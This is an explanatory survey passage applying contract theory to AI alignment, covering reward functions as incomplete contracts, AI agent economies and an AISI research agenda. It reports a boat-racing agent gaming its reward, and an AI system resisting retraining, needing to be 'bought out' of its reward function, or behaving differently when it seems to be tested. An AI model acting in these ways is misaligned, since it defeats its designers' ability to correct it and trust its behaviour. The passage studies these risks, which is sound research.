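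Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this support expansion, because the merged answer contains kinds of content that no single prompt would elicit together. They prove that combining answers can help only through this or one of two other mechanisms. In one, the combined answer lies beyond the limits of what the model can produce. In the other, each separate answer is at a limit and the combined answer is within it. All three mechanisms occurred when they had three OpenAI models compile reading lists. The copies in their theoretical model have no goals of their own, so the only difficulty is specifying what the designer wants.

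*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes some early economic work on markets involving AI. Dirk Bergemann and coauthors studied how a seller should price language models of different abilities. Andreas Haupt and coauthors found that learning agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with one another. Hadfield and Koh point out that people also rely on informal agreements, which usually work because one side can pay the other. However, an AI agent trained to serve as many customers as possible may be unable to make payments or benefit from receiving them.

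### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to do what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function used to train an AI system to a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Contracts between people have similar gaps because the parties cannot always foresee a situation, describe it clearly or prove to a court that it occurred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

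"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2019) applies Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of agents with several tasks to the design of reward functions. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a designer might reduce a self-driving car's reward for speed so that a weaker and less reliable reward for courtesy still has an effect. The analogy is limited because a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about teaching well, while a car trained only on its reward function has no reason to be courteous unless that function rewards courtesy.

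Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is that people use outside norms to fill the gaps in contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in his way. He walks around it although the contract doesn't mention vases, because he knows that he would feel guilty for breaking it, or that his employer or a court would hold him responsible. A robot rewarded in the same way would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need AI systems that can consult such norms. They do not think designers can build in a fixed list of values instead, because the right way to treat the vase depends on the circumstances, such as whether the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

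This case for contract theory relies mostly on a different branch of the field from the one computer scientists took up. Researchers in algorithmic contract theory usually assume that a contract can set a payment for every outcome, and they look for the best payments. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focus on outcomes that nobody thought to include in the contract.

### Does an AI system fit the model?

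In the standard model, the agent dislikes effort and values money. Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent need not dislike work, and that designers may be able to give it a reward function that rules out shirking, which would make monitoring and incentive payments unnecessary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a similar objection, that a designer and her AI system share a goal because she chose it. They reply that the system pursues the goal she wrote down, which may not be the one she intended. Once training has begun, the designer and the system can have conflicting interests, even if the system is too simple to resist correction.

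This reply shows that there can be a conflict, but it doesn't restore the standard contract problem. The designer pays no money for the rewards in a reward function, so she has no payments to minimize, and results about how much profit a simple contract loses do not apply. Results about which behaviour a principal can induce at all are more relevant, as they are for grades. The objection doesn't affect contracts for text generation, because the client pays a company, and companies value money.

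A principal may also not know what an AI system can do. Carroll's robustness theorem allows for unknown actions, but *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the theorem excludes actions that could severely harm the principal. In the running example, the best guarantee came from a share of 58%, which gave the agent 1.46. Suppose he also has a free action that earns 7 with probability 0.4 and otherwise causes a loss of 1,000. Limited liability protects him from the loss, so he expects 1.62 and takes this action. The principal then loses about 599 on average. Any contract that gets the agent to do costly work is vulnerable to such an action.

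AISI asks what mechanism would be best for a principal who must balance the risk of such harm against the system's usefulness. The agenda is part of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million according to the Alignment Forum version of *Economic Theory and Game Theory*.

The third difficulty is that developers shape an AI system's preferences, whereas economists usually take the agent's preferences as given. If a system behaves badly, its developers can retrain it to change those preferences, a tool that employers lack. But as AISI notes, a system that knows it is in training may act to avoid being changed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare changing a system's reward function to renegotiating a contract. A powerful system might have to be "bought out" of its old reward function before it would accept a new one, and the old function would determine how much it had to be offered.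 Designers could plan for this when they write the first reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their ideas about such systems speculative.

Developers shape AI systems' preferences but do not fully control them. Hadfield and Koh warn that, with AI systems, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", and they cite evidence that language models lack stable preferences. Rauba and colleagues address the related doubt that AI systems may not be rational. They argue that utility maximization describes these systems better than it describes people, because developers train them to optimize an objective. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues similarly expect programmed agents to show a "hyper-rationality" that is harder to attribute to humans.

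It is hard to write a contract for an agent, even a perfectly rational one, without knowing what he wants. The principal could try to learn this from his responses to different contracts, but the known learning algorithms need stable responses, which an AI system does not give if it changes with training or behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Rauba and colleagues concede that the notion of a contract is "ill-defined" for language models, and suggest treating a model's public release as the start of the contract.
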